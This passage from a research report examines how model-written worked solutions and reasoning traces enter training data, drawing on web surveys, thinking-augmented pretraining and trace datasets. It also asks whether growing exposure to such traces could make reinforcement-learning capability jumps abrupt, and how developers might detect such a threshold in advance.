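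For tasks that require search, the priming experiments suggest that small models, at least, need exposure to these behaviours to benefit from reinforcement learning within a realistic budget. A larger model, a well-chosen instruction, easier starting problems or an algorithm that favours rare tokens can each reduce the exposure needed. For tasks that a model can solve by working straight through, exposure may help but isn't necessary, and knowing the individual steps matters more. The exposure doesn't have to come from another model's reasoning in either case, because enough well-selected, ordinary human text seems to provide it.

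## How much model-written reasoning reaches training data

If models learn to check and retry from the text they train on, their training data will change as other models write more of it. Most measurements of this change count model-written text of every kind, which says little about reasoning. For the equation √(x + 6) = x, the relevant differences are these:

- Model-written text in general includes product descriptions, travel guides and news summaries. A page of this kind may contain no reasoning at all.
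- A worked solution gives the finished argument: "Squaring gives x² − x − 6 = 0, so x is 3 or −2. Only 3 fits the original equation."
- A full reasoning trace also contains the detours. The model guesses a few values, gives up, squares both sides, almost answers 1, then tests −2 and corrects itself.

Among model-written text, only worked solutions and reasoning traces are relevant to gains from reinforcement learning. Solutions can teach the individual steps, which Zhang and colleagues' small models needed before reinforcement learning could extend their abilities. Traces can also teach backtracking, which finished solutions seldom show. Other model-written text, such as hotel descriptions, would teach neither, even in large amounts.

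### What share of the web models now write

Many developers take much of their pretraining text from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that takes a snapshot of the public web roughly once a month. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled 71 of its snapshots, from January 2019 to August 2026. They drew 20,000 domains from each snapshot, grouped by how central they are in the web's network of links, and picked pages at random within each domain. They collected 5.1 million pages with at least 500 characters of main text and weighted them to represent the whole archive.

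Language models had written or edited text on an estimated 24% of pages in August 2026, with an interval from 22.9% to 24.4%. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

Such estimates depend heavily on the detectors' mistakes. If a detector catches a share s of AI pages and wrongly flags a share f of human ones, the share θ of pages with AI text follows from the share it flags:

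$$\theta = \frac{\text{flagged} - f}{s - f}$$

The main detector, Open Pangram, is a language model trained on labelled examples. It flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022, when the web contained hardly any AI text, and detected 72% of the AI text in an English benchmark. If it flagged 20% of a sample, the formula would give (0.20 − 0.045)/(0.72 − 0.045), or about 23%. Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this correction, which let the error rates vary with language, length and type of site, and added a second detector for English pages, Binoculars, which flags text that is unusually predictable to language models. Their figures are least reliable outside English, where Open Pangram detected only 36% of the AI text in a benchmark that lacks many of the sample's languages.

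In the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) took 10,000 random English-language pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots. They found significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of the pages from July 2026. This is much lower than Visokay and colleagues' estimate of 32.8% for English-only pages a month later, although both teams used Open Pangram on the same archive.

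Part of the gap comes from the treatment of errors. Bestvater and colleagues counted flagged pages without correcting for missed ones, and their cut-off flagged only about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. For missed pages to explain the whole gap, the detector would have to catch only about 28% of AI pages at that cut-off, which seems low for this detector. The choice of pages probably matters too, since Visokay and colleagues' minimum length excluded 42% of the pages in the archive. The Pew Research Center also ran 62,370 of its pages through a commercial detector from the same developer. The two detectors gave the same result for 96% of pages, but results would often match by chance when most pages are human-written. Cohen's kappa, which discounts chance agreement, was a more modest 0.61.

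AI text is far more common on newly published pages than on the web as a whole. In the Pew sample from July 2026, 35% of pages dated after ChatGPT's release showed signs of AI text, though only 10% to 15% of pages have a date. Researchers at Imperial College London, the Internet Archive and Stanford University also found a share of about 35% among English-language websites newly published by mid-2025, according to The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform*.

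Ordinary quality filters for web pages let plenty of model-written prose into training data. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) looked for websites whose prose comes mostly from language models. It scored 15 pages per site with the Binoculars detector and classified each site by the spread of scores, so that a few misjudged pages would not decide the result. On test sites, this method wrongly flagged 0.12% of the human-written ones and missed about 2% of the machine-written ones. It classified 20.9% of the sites that Common Crawl archived between January and July 2026 as mostly machine-written, up from 2.0% in late 2022.

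Every page in that count had passed the quality filter of Dolma, a corpus for training language models, and a check for text repeated across the same site. The researchers call the result a lower bound because their detector misses text from the newest models. But the count covers only sites with 15 suitable English pages, about a third of the sites that had any such pages.

None of these studies measures reasoning text separately. Visokay and colleagues break their results down by language, length, domain type and position in the link network, and these breakdowns give some reason to doubt that model-written reasoning has grown as fast as model-written text overall. Their estimate is 29.5% for .com pages but only 6.1% for .edu pages. Nearly four fifths of the growth since 2021 came from the least connected domains, which belong mostly to small businesses, local organisations and individuals.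 Small-business sites, for example, are unlikely to contain worked proofs.

### A search for traces in web text

*OpenThoughts* (2025) describes a project to build public datasets for training reasoning models. The researchers considered collecting reasoning traces from the web instead of generating them. They trained a simple text classifier to distinguish 114,000 existing traces from ordinary pages in DCLM-RefinedWeb, a filtered corpus made from Common Crawl, and then read some of the pages it ranked as most similar to traces. These pages did not resemble a reasoning model's working, so the researchers concluded that Common Crawl does not contain large amounts of such text.

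This is useful evidence about the web before 2025 but provides little information about the web now, because the corpus dates from 2024 or earlier, before DeepSeek published R1-Zero and its traces. Reading the top-ranked pages also gives no estimate of how many traces a corpus contains, particularly if the classifier learned to recognise the layout of its examples more than their reasoning.

Discussions between people also contain some of these behaviours. For *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), researchers had GPT-4o list phrases typical of an "aha moment" and searched OpenWebMath for similar wording. Many matches came from forum threads in which several users tried different approaches, dropped some and corrected one another, although forums are common in OpenWebMath anyway. The researchers suggest that long reasoning in models may have originated in human dialogue.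 That would fit the Countdown experiment in which priming with conversations worked better than priming with monologues.

Threads in which people argue about algebra make model-written reasoning harder to count, because a classifier that detects backtracking will flag them too. An AI detector will flag any model-written page, whether or not it contains reasoning. Counting model-written reasoning would therefore require both tests on the same pages.

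### How reasoning arrives by accident

The best-documented accidental route is through chatbot answers copied onto web pages. In a statement reproduced in the *DeepSeek Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, DeepSeek said that it trained DeepSeek-V3-Base only on plain web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data. The company added that some of the pages contained a significant number of answers from OpenAI's models. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek's researchers told the referees of their *Nature* paper that R1 had not learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples, but that its base model would have taken in whatever AI-generated text was already on the web.

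Those copied answers were probably finished solutions. OpenAI did not show users o1's full reasoning traces, and closed developers generally still hide their models' traces or show only a summary. A user who posts a chatbot's solution to √(x + 6) = x usually posts the tidy derivation, without the wrong guesses that came before it. Copied answers can therefore add many worked solutions to the web but very few complete traces.

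Open models removed that limit. *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2026) recounts that users could see the long traces of models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's QwQ, and that other developers began collecting these traces into public datasets. Traces from those datasets can reach a general training corpus when, for example, someone posts them on a forum or blog, or saves a model's output in a code repository along with the program that produced it. Microsoft evidently took the risk seriously, since it excluded sites that host such datasets from MAI-Thinking-1's training data.

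Crawling and deduplication limit how much model-written reasoning reaches training data. Large datasets are usually stored in compressed files, which a crawl of ordinary web pages doesn't read. Deduplication removes extra copies, so a popular trace that hundreds of sites repost may appear only once. But it keeps different traces for the same problem, because they share little more than the question.

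Quality filters may remove a larger share of traces than of ordinary model-written prose. Dolma's filter deletes lines that don't end in punctuation and rejects pages with heavy repetition or too few ordinary words. A trace for our equation would lose the line "x² − x − 6 = 0", and a trace that repeats a calculation many times could be rejected entirely. Filters designed for mathematical text presumably remove less of this material. He and Govindan's result therefore shows that model-written articles pass quality filters, but not that traces do.

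### Adding thinking to ordinary documents

Developers who want traces in their training data do not have to wait for them to appear online. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Augmented Pre-Training*, describe a method for adding them to almost any text:

1. Take a document from the pretraining corpus and keep at most its first 2,000 tokens.
2. Ask an open reasoning model to simulate an expert's thought process while analysing the document, for up to 8,000 tokens.
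3. Attach the resulting trace to the end of the document.
4. Train the new model to predict the combined text in the usual way.

If a page solves our equation without explanation, the added text might work out why −2 fails. The researchers argue that some tokens are hard to learn directly because they result from several unstated steps, and that writing out those steps makes the tokens easier to predict. The method also gives difficult material more weight without special selection. In a sample of 20,000 documents, those that called for advanced reasoning received traces about 50% longer than those that called for none.

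Wang and colleagues at Microsoft Research trained two 8-billion-parameter models from scratch on 100 billion tokens each, using ordinary documents for one and documents with added thinking for the other. They then fine-tuned both on the same traces from DeepSeek-R1.

| Test | Ordinary documents | With added thinking |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, after pretraining | 19.2% | 50.1% |
| MATH, after pretraining | 9.1% | 21.8% |
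| MATH-500, after SFT | 33.8% | 82.4% |
| AIME 2024, after SFT | 1.0% | 35.2% |

The researchers estimate that the method reaches the same performance with a third of the training tokens. This estimate excludes the over 10 trillion tokens used to train Qwen3-8B, the model that wrote the traces. Some of the improvement presumably comes from Qwen's knowledge, as in any training on a stronger model's text.

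The method also worked in mid-training. After 100 billion tokens of augmented text and the same SFT, Llama-3.2-3B solved 18.6% of AIME 2024 problems, compared with 5.8% after SFT alone. Qwen2.5-7B's score rose less in relative terms, from 50.5% to 57.5%. Wang and colleagues think Llama improved more because its pretraining had included less reasoning-intensive text. The comparison did not include a model mid-trained on the same documents without the added thinking, so the mathematical web pages among them could account for part of the gain, as such pages did in *OctoThinker*. The experiments also stopped at SFT, so they do not show how much the added traces would help under reinforcement learning.

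The model that writes the traces doesn't need to be especially strong. In a shorter test, Llama scored 17.7% on AIME 2024 when trained on traces from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, compared with 11.7% when the traces came from a 7-billion-parameter model of the same family. Generating the traces for 100 billion training tokens took about 20,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia A100s, which a small company could afford.

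### Datasets of complete traces

Reasoning-trace datasets made for SFT are another deliberate source. Guha and colleagues built one in stages, running more than 1,000 experiments to decide where to get questions, how to filter them and which model should answer. The largest version, OpenThoughts3, contains 1.2 million examples written by QwQ-32B. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on it scored 53% on AIME 2025, about 15 points higher than DeepSeek's model of the same size fine-tuned on R1's traces.

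Their results suggest that such datasets are easy to enlarge. Sampling several answers to each question increased the number of examples at least 16-fold and still improved the trained model. QwQ-32B was a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1, although it scored lower on the tests. None of their methods for checking answers and discarding bad ones helped significantly, which fits the earlier finding that priming works even with wrong solutions. A developer can therefore produce useful traces for problems whose answers nobody has checked.

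Other collections are of similar size. Guha and colleagues compare theirs with sets of 1 million and 1.4 million examples, and DeepSeek used a private set of 800,000 for its distilled models. Mixture-of-Thoughts, which Wang and colleagues used for SFT, contains 350,000 traces from DeepSeek-R1 and about 2 billion tokens, or roughly 5,700 per trace.

Developers can add a dataset of model-written reasoning traces to pretraining or mid-training as well as SFT. If they do, the base model that later researchers download has already been trained on those traces.

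### What open developers put in their mixtures

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on long reasoning traces is now routine. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a review of more than 150 studies and system reports, lists it among the methods that recur across DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3, Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron and other models. SFT happens after pretraining, so its use alone doesn't show what text the base model learned from.

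Several developers also use the same kind of data earlier, for example in mid-training for OLMo-3 and in pretraining for MiMo-7B, SmolLM3 and Qwen3. Nvidia's *Front-Loading Reasoning* also reports earlier use, but in an experiment rather than in a released Nemotron model.

"Reasoning data" can mean short worked solutions, full traces or both. A mixture with 20% of one may prepare a model quite differently from a mixture with 20% of the other, as happened with the long and short branches in *OctoThinker*. A developer's description of its mixture is therefore of limited use unless it gives a separate token count for each. Li and colleagues recommend that developers who release reasoning data also record which model wrote it and how they filtered it, because a trained model can learn a teacher model's habits as well as its answers.

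### One million traces

The same reasoning traces can make up very different shares of the training data, depending on the stage in which they are used. As an illustration, suppose a developer has one million traces of 10,000 tokens each, or 10 billion tokens in total. That number of traces is realistic for a public dataset, but they are nearly twice as long as the average trace in Mixture-of-Thoughts. The table gives the share they would make up in stages of different lengths, each modelled on a stage described in this report.

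| Stage containing the traces | Total tokens | Share made up of traces |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining as long as MAI-Thinking-1's | 30 trillion | 0.03% |
| Mid-training as long as MAI-Thinking-1's | 3.55 trillion | 0.3% |
| Mid-training as long as Wang and colleagues' | 100 billion | 10% |
| Final stage as long as *OctoThinker*'s | 20 billion | 50% |

The same traces make up a tiny share of the training data in the first case and half of it in the last. Their position in training matters as well as their share, because when a model is trained on them late, little other training can shift its style before reinforcement learning starts.

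At the rate Wang and colleagues report, generating 10 billion tokens of thinking would take about 3,000 processor hours, or a little over a day on 100 processors. A developer that wants traces to make up a tenth of a short mid-training stage can therefore quickly generate enough of them, without any change in what people publish online.

### Deliberate and accidental supply compared

Developers that add reasoning traces on purpose almost certainly get far more of them that way than from the web. In Wang and colleagues' from-scratch experiment, the model trained on ordinary text went through about three times as many documents as the model trained on augmented text, so roughly two thirds of the augmented text, or 67 billion tokens, must have been added thinking. That is equivalent to 6.7 million complete traces of 10,000 tokens each.

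In Visokay and colleagues' study, the average Common Crawl snapshot has 1.59 billion pages with enough text to be counted. If 24% of them contain AI text, that is about 380 million pages. To supply 6.7 million reasoning traces by accident, about one in 57 of those pages would have to contain a complete trace and survive filtering. That seems very unlikely while most model-written pages are marketing copy and general articles.

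A smaller accidental supply is harder to rule out. If one in every 380 pages with AI text contained a complete trace, each snapshot would hold a million traces, and no survey described here could confirm or exclude a rate like that. For a developer like Microsoft, which tried to avoid model-written reasoning, the accidental route is the only one that matters. Worked solutions are more likely than traces to arrive this way in large numbers, because they are what chatbots show users and people copy.

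Repeating the *OpenThoughts* search on a 2026 crawl would answer much of this question, especially if people labelled a random sample of the matches and the researchers repeated the count after standard filtering. Outsiders would still be unable to measure closed developers' training mixtures, which can include hidden traces from the developers' own models that never appear on the web.

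## Whether more model-written reasoning could make capability jumps abrupt

Reasoning written by language models is becoming more common in training data, and exposure to reasoning can decide whether reinforcement learning works. Some future base model might therefore pass a threshold that its predecessors missed, and an ordinary RLVR run would then improve it far more than anyone expected. The argument for this has five premises:

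1. The amount of model-written reasoning in training data is growing.
2. It survives filtering, and models learn reasoning behaviours from it.
3. Over some range of exposure, the gain from a fixed RLVR run rises steeply.
4. In some domain, the most capable models are still below that range.
5. Nobody measures that domain while models cross the range.

All five conditions have to hold in the same domain, which is difficult. Newer base models have already learned from model-written reasoning in domains where there is a lot of it, such as mathematics. Where base models still rarely check their work or retry, it is most likely because neither people nor models have written down much reasoning of that kind.

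### Whether the text is growing and models learn from it

Deliberate additions alone establish that model-written reasoning is growing in mathematics and code, where a developer can generate billions of tokens of traces in days. The evidence about the web is weaker because the surveys that find AI text on about a quarter of pages don't count reasoning separately. Developers can also try to keep AI text out of their training data, as Microsoft did for MAI-Thinking-1. The first premise therefore holds for developers that want traces, in the domains where they generate them, but is unproven elsewhere.

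Coding agents, which are models that run commands and edit files on their own, provide a new source of text from long tasks. Their logs are full of plans, errors and second attempts. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* values the median OpenAI researcher's use of such agents in October 2026 at $2,400 a day at list prices, up 62% in a month. For the heaviest tenth of users, it was at least $23,000 a day. A company that trained on logs like these could increase its supply of long reasoning very quickly, without needing any of it to appear on the web first.

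Models can learn the behaviours from model-written text. Llama caught up with Qwen on Countdown after training on 8.3 million tokens of it. But when Cai and colleagues paired solutions with the wrong puzzles, models learned only the wording of backtracking. Ordinary web filters may also delete lines of algebra or reject repetitive traces. Developers can exempt the traces they add themselves from those filters, so the second premise is sound for deliberate additions but doubtful for traces that arrive through a web crawl.

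### How steep the rise is

The best controlled evidence for a steep range comes from Zhang and colleagues' tiny models, which gained nothing on longer school problems at 0.1% exposure and up to 60 points at 1%. For large models, the most relevant evidence is OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI tests how well its base models predict text kept out of training, and reports the result as log-perplexity:

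$$\log \text{PPL} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(\text{token}_i \mid \text{earlier tokens})$$

Lower values mean better prediction, and small improvements in average prediction went with large changes in what the models could do. With natural logarithms, GPT-3.5's value of about 0.99 means that it gave the actual next token a geometric mean probability of 37%. GPT-4's value of about 0.91 corresponds to 40%. According to the essay, models became able to use written reasoning productively between those two levels, and OpenAI later built its reasoning models on that ability. Below 0.8, which corresponds to probabilities above 45%, the essay reports "transformative capabilities" in cybersecurity and mathematics.

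Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports a more specific example from the same essay. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for over a year. After an upgrade to a model at about 0.76, the models began solving long-standing questions one after another.

These levels are a weak test of the third premise, because people matched them to capabilities afterwards. An ability may also have grown for some time before it was useful enough to notice. Log-perplexity measures prediction in general, so the series can't separate exposure to reasoning from better architectures or more computing power. The premise also assumes a *fixed* RLVR run, but a developer whose run isn't improving can train for longer, give partial credit or start with easier problems. A steep range is likely for a narrow skill under an unchanged recipe, but it is less likely to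 remain once a developer tries to fix the recipe.

### Where a threshold could still lie

In mathematics and coding, the most capable models are almost certainly past any threshold for verification and backtracking. Several base models already write "wait" and revise their work before any reinforcement learning, and many developers deliberately add reasoning traces to the training data. Any remaining threshold would have to be in kinds of work where people seldom record their failures.

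Learning from one's own repeated attempts may be one such area. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) introduced EBR-bench, a benchmark built on a complex board game, and reported that AI systems struggled to learn from experience. Players who gradually change their strategy over many games leave little written reasoning behind. But the systems' difficulty with one game doesn't show that a lack of such text is the cause.

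Experimental projects that take a researcher about a week are a more consequential case. Suppose a researcher tests whether a new way of ordering training data improves a small model. The new method is ahead by four points at first, but she notices that the two runs used different test questions, and the gain vanishes when she repeats both with the same ones. She then tries a second version of the idea and drops it. If she publishes anything, it will probably be one line saying that ordering made no difference. The check and the two abandoned approaches stay in her notes, so training a model on published papers is much like training it on the flawless Countdown solutions that turned out to be poor preparation for reinforcement learning.

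Agents were still far from completing such projects in 2026. By OpenAI's internal estimates, their success rate rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight. A 40-hour project contains about seven of the longer tasks. If all seven had to succeed and their outcomes were independent, an agent with a 35% success rate would complete 0.06% of projects. An agent that noticed each failure and retried that task once would complete 2.1%, over thirty times as many.

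| Success on each of seven parts | Project succeeds without retries | With one retry per failed part |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 0.06% | 2.1% |
| 60% | 2.8% | 30% |
| 80% | 21% | 75% |
| 90% | 48% | 93% |

The table is only an illustration, since in real projects some parts can fail harmlessly and some mistakes ruin everything after them. But it shows why verification and backtracking should matter more in a long project than in a short problem. A steady rise in the reliability of each part could look like a sudden jump in the success rate of whole projects, as with programs that must pass 20 tests.

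There may also be fewer chances to reinforce a rare behaviour on long projects. If a developer could run only 50,000 attempts, about a hundredth of R1-Zero's total, a behaviour that appeared in one attempt in ten thousand would occur about five times. However, a long attempt contains hundreds of decisions and so more occasions to check something, though a single reward at the end covers them all.

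### Whether mathematics would remove it

Transfer from mathematics would undermine the fourth premise. A model that has learned to check whether −2 solves √(x + 6) = x might also check a surprising experimental result, without having read thousands of laboratory notebooks. The model that Kuaishou trained only on mathematics offers some support for this, because it also tried its new checking on programming tasks. OpenAI's breakdown by type of work offers some too. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, compared with 35% for launching them and 25% for writing code for the systems that serve models to users. Monitoring a run largely means noticing when something has gone wrong, so these agents do not seem to lack the habit of checking experiments.

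Transfer has limits, however. Practice on other puzzles helped Sun and colleagues' model only when it involved a closely related skill. Substituting −2 into the equation immediately exposes the mistake, but a faulty experiment can produce a plausible number, and the researcher has to know that a four-point gain from such a small change is suspicious. That knowledge has to come from the field itself. Bug reports, failed replications and code reviews contain a good deal of it, so complete records of week-long projects may not be necessary.

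Models therefore probably learn the general habit of checking from mathematics, and so need less exposure to checking in experimental work. But there may still be a threshold of exposure for learning what to check, or for learning to return to a decision made days earlier.

Performance on real research still lags, as the fourth premise requires. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that models manage far shorter tasks inside OpenAI and Google than benchmarks suggest. By Naam's reading, the length of task that OpenAI's models complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than popular forecasts implied. But the lag could reflect missing tools, poor memory or unclear instructions as easily as a lack of exposure. The fourth premise is possible but has the least support of the five. In its best candidate domain, success at the shorter tasks has been rising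 steadily.

### When added text makes answers alike

Model-written text could also weaken later reinforcement learning by making a base model's answers too similar. For example, two base models might each solve 10% of problems on a single attempt. One varies its approach and has a 10% chance of solving each problem. The other always uses the same approach, which works every time on a tenth of the problems and never on the rest.

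| Base model | pass@1 | pass@16 | Groups of 16 with mixed rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied approaches | 10% | 81% | 81% |
| One approach | 10% | 10% | 0% |

GRPO provides a training signal only when a group of answers to the same problem includes both right and wrong ones. Two models could therefore get the same score on an ordinary test but differ in how well GRPO can train them. A model that gives a mix of right and wrong answers to most problems could be trained on most of them, while a model that gets each problem either always right or always wrong would provide no training signal.

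Real models are nowhere near this extreme, but Zhao and colleagues found a milder version in 2025, when a heavily repeated model-written dataset led reinforcement learning to settle on a less accurate format. The web may be moving in the same direction. According to The Decoder, the researchers who measured AI text on new English-language websites also concluded that it was making the internet more uniform.

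Other evidence suggests that developers can avoid much of the damage. Guha and colleagues sampled repeatedly from a single teacher model and still improved the model they trained, and *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data* (2026) reports that later reinforcement learning worked better after training on several approaches to each problem. The benefit evidently depends on how varied the reasoning is, and the number of tokens alone is a poor guide to that variety. If the supply of traces grows but they all resemble one another, the gain from RLVR could level off or fall instead of jumping.

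### Whether anyone would be watching

Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI's Pachocki expects more new capabilities when the log-perplexity of its next base models reaches 0.68 to 0.70. He doesn't know which capabilities will appear, and says that OpenAI may not be testing for them. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a related difficulty at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, where the capabilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve.

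Some tests do measure performance on long projects, though. The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI systems can complete freelance projects from start to finish, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The best success rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026, according to *Import AI 464* (Clark, 2026). Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, runs a private test, AA-Briefcase, which uses knowledge-work projects lasting several weeks, each with many linked tasks and thousands of files. OpenAI measures its own agents on research tasks.

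These tests show that the fifth premise is too strong as stated. It is more plausible that someone would notice the improvement, but only in a finished model and without having tracked the behaviours behind it. A success rate of 16.1% on freelance projects doesn't measure how often the model checked its work, or how close it had been to the threshold a few months earlier.

### What would smooth or sharpen a jump

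Frequent model releases can split one large rise in capability into several smaller ones. Four models set new records on a broad index of AI capabilities between 5 February and 9 June 2026. An ability that took four months to develop across the industry could therefore reach the public in several steps.

Averaging over a mixture of skills smooths measured progress further. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, improved very unevenly on earlier Claude models, according to the blogger thezvi's comparison in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. Success at formalising the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem for a computer to check rose from 21% to 35%. Compared with Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 scored about one point higher on a test of command-line work and almost six points lower on a test of building programs. thezvi singles out the gain on the Remote Labor Index as large and important.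 An average over such tests can rise moderately while one ability changes a great deal, so looking for a threshold requires separate scores for each skill.

How abrupt a jump is also depends on how quickly the training data changes. If the share of long-project reasoning in a developer's mixture increased by 30% with each model, going from 0.1% to 1% would take about nine models. A new mid-training mixture can make the same increase in one model. OLMo-3's developers made "wait" a hundred times more frequent within a single stage of training. Deliberate additions are therefore more likely to cause an abrupt jump than a gradual build-up on the web, though the developer would know what it had changed. The jump is sharper still on all-or-nothing tasks, as the arithmetic for a seven-part project shows.

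Base models also seem to be changing faster. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyse OpenAI's figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* and find that log-perplexity on a sample of OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026. A fall of 0.05 takes over two years at the earlier rate and less than four months at the later one. If a threshold exists along this path, each new model now moves much further towards it than earlier models did.

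This acceleration isn't evidence that model-written reasoning is the cause. OpenAI attributes it mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and only partly to automation, according to the Free Press Journal. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* also raises two problems with the measurements. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can shift the score, and the held-out dataset is small. thezvi still doubts that the shape of the curve is an artefact.

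### The record since GPT-4

The broad index mentioned above is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. In the table from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the two largest increases in the record score both came in late 2024. The record was 130.0 until 12 September, when OpenAI released o1-preview, which scored 135.8, and the smaller o1-mini, which scored 136.6. On 17 December, o1 raised the record to 142.7. No later record up to June 2026 beat the previous one by much more than 3 points. Epoch first put GPT-6 Astra at 167 in September 2026, about 4.5 points above the June record.

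Those two steps look like what a threshold would produce, since o1 was the first reasoning model. But the publicly available reasoning traces in today's training data cannot have caused them, because OpenAI hid o1's full traces and DeepSeek did not publish R1 until January 2025. OpenAI may have trained on reasoning from its own models, but outsiders can't check whether it did.

Adding reinforcement learning to an existing base model could explain steps of this size without any change in pretraining exposure. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 share a base model and score 133.1 and 139.7 on the index. The 6.6-point difference comes from what DeepSeek did after pretraining, which included supervised fine-tuning on reasoning traces as well as reinforcement learning. The "thinking" version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scores only about a point higher than the standard version, though the uncertainty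 around both scores is large enough to hide a bigger difference.

OpenAI's perplexity figures fit this explanation. The essay says that GPT-4 could already use written reasoning productively, and thezvi points out that pretraining scores barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. On that account, the base models had met the precondition well before late 2024, and the jump came when OpenAI introduced a training method that could exploit it. This supports the idea that exposure comes first and rewards build on it. It also means that a jump need not coincide with crossing a threshold in exposure.

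Even the date of the acceleration depends on the analysis. Epoch AI once placed it in April 2024, five months before o1-preview, and said only that it "roughly coincides" with reasoning models. Epoch AI's summary of that analysis put growth in the best score at about 8 points a year before the break and 15 after it. The later analysis gives 6 points a year for non-reasoning models and 14 for reasoning models, but it sorted the models into those two groups before fitting the lines. Epoch AI also compared several kinds of curve on four measures of progress, and on three of them two separate straight lines predicted unseen data best. This is evidence for a change of pace around that time, but it doesn't separate the effect of exposure from the effects of reward training, longer answers or larger budgets, because all of these arrived together.

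The newest score is more striking. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November 2026, compared with 169 for GPT-6 Astra. (Both figures use a revised scoring method, which moved scores by about one point on average.) Epoch's earlier trend line projected about 168 for that date, with a 90% interval extending up to about 174, so Fable 5.2 was roughly five months ahead of the trend and near the top of the interval. Bogaart and colleagues caution that this is "just one data point".

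If more such scores follow, there will be strong possible explanations other than exposure. New computing capacity has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, by Epoch's count. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it used to, though METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR guessed that AI's contribution to research accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Faster research would improve data, algorithms and reward training at once, and the index would show only the combined effect.

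### Seeing a threshold before a full run

A developer can find out whether a model is near a threshold before the model is finished. Log-perplexity could show that a base model has changed substantially, but not which ability is about to appear. It is also an average over all text, and behaviours that have yet to be trained are too rare to affect it much. Three narrower measurements would help, each repeated on successive checkpoints of the same model.

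A developer can estimate how often a model checks its work or changes approach by counting these behaviours in sampled answers from the domain of interest, with people auditing some of the labels. If a behaviour doesn't occur in n independent answers, its true rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 answers. Generating that many takes little compute for equations but a lot for week-long projects. For those, it would be more practical to plant an error in a half-finished project and watch whether the model finds it. This test measures whether a model can respond to an error, an ability that may develop well before the model checks its work unprompted.

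**Pass@k with many attempts** can reveal gains that pass@1 misses. Suppose a checkpoint's chance of solving a typical problem in one attempt rises from 0.01% to 0.1%. Its pass@1 would still be close to zero and look unchanged on most tests, but its pass@1,000 would rise from about 10% to 63%. Graders would have to check the reasoning as well as the answers, because one of a thousand attempts could easily reach the right answer by luck. If pass@k fell while pass@1 held steady, that would be an early sign that the model's attempts had become less varied.

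In short RLVR trials, the developer gives each checkpoint the same small amount of reward training and compares the gains. In *OctoThinker*, two checkpoints that had scored about the same before reward training differed after it. If the gain grows sharply from one checkpoint to the next, a full run on the later one may produce an unexpectedly large jump in capability.

Short trials can wrongly suggest that no jump is coming. Sun and colleagues' model spent about 450 steps below 1% before it improved, so a 200-step trial would have missed the improvement. Tracking how often the behaviour occurs may reveal change sooner. Under the plain gradient rule, if b is the rate of a rare behaviour, 1/b falls by nearly the same amount at every step. If the rate rises from 1% to 1.11% in 100 steps, 1/b has fallen from 100 to 90, and the steep climb should come after roughly 1,000 steps. Distinguishing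 1% from 1.11% takes about 80,000 answers at each point. For a behaviour a hundred times rarer, it would take about eight million, more than R1-Zero sampled in its entire run.
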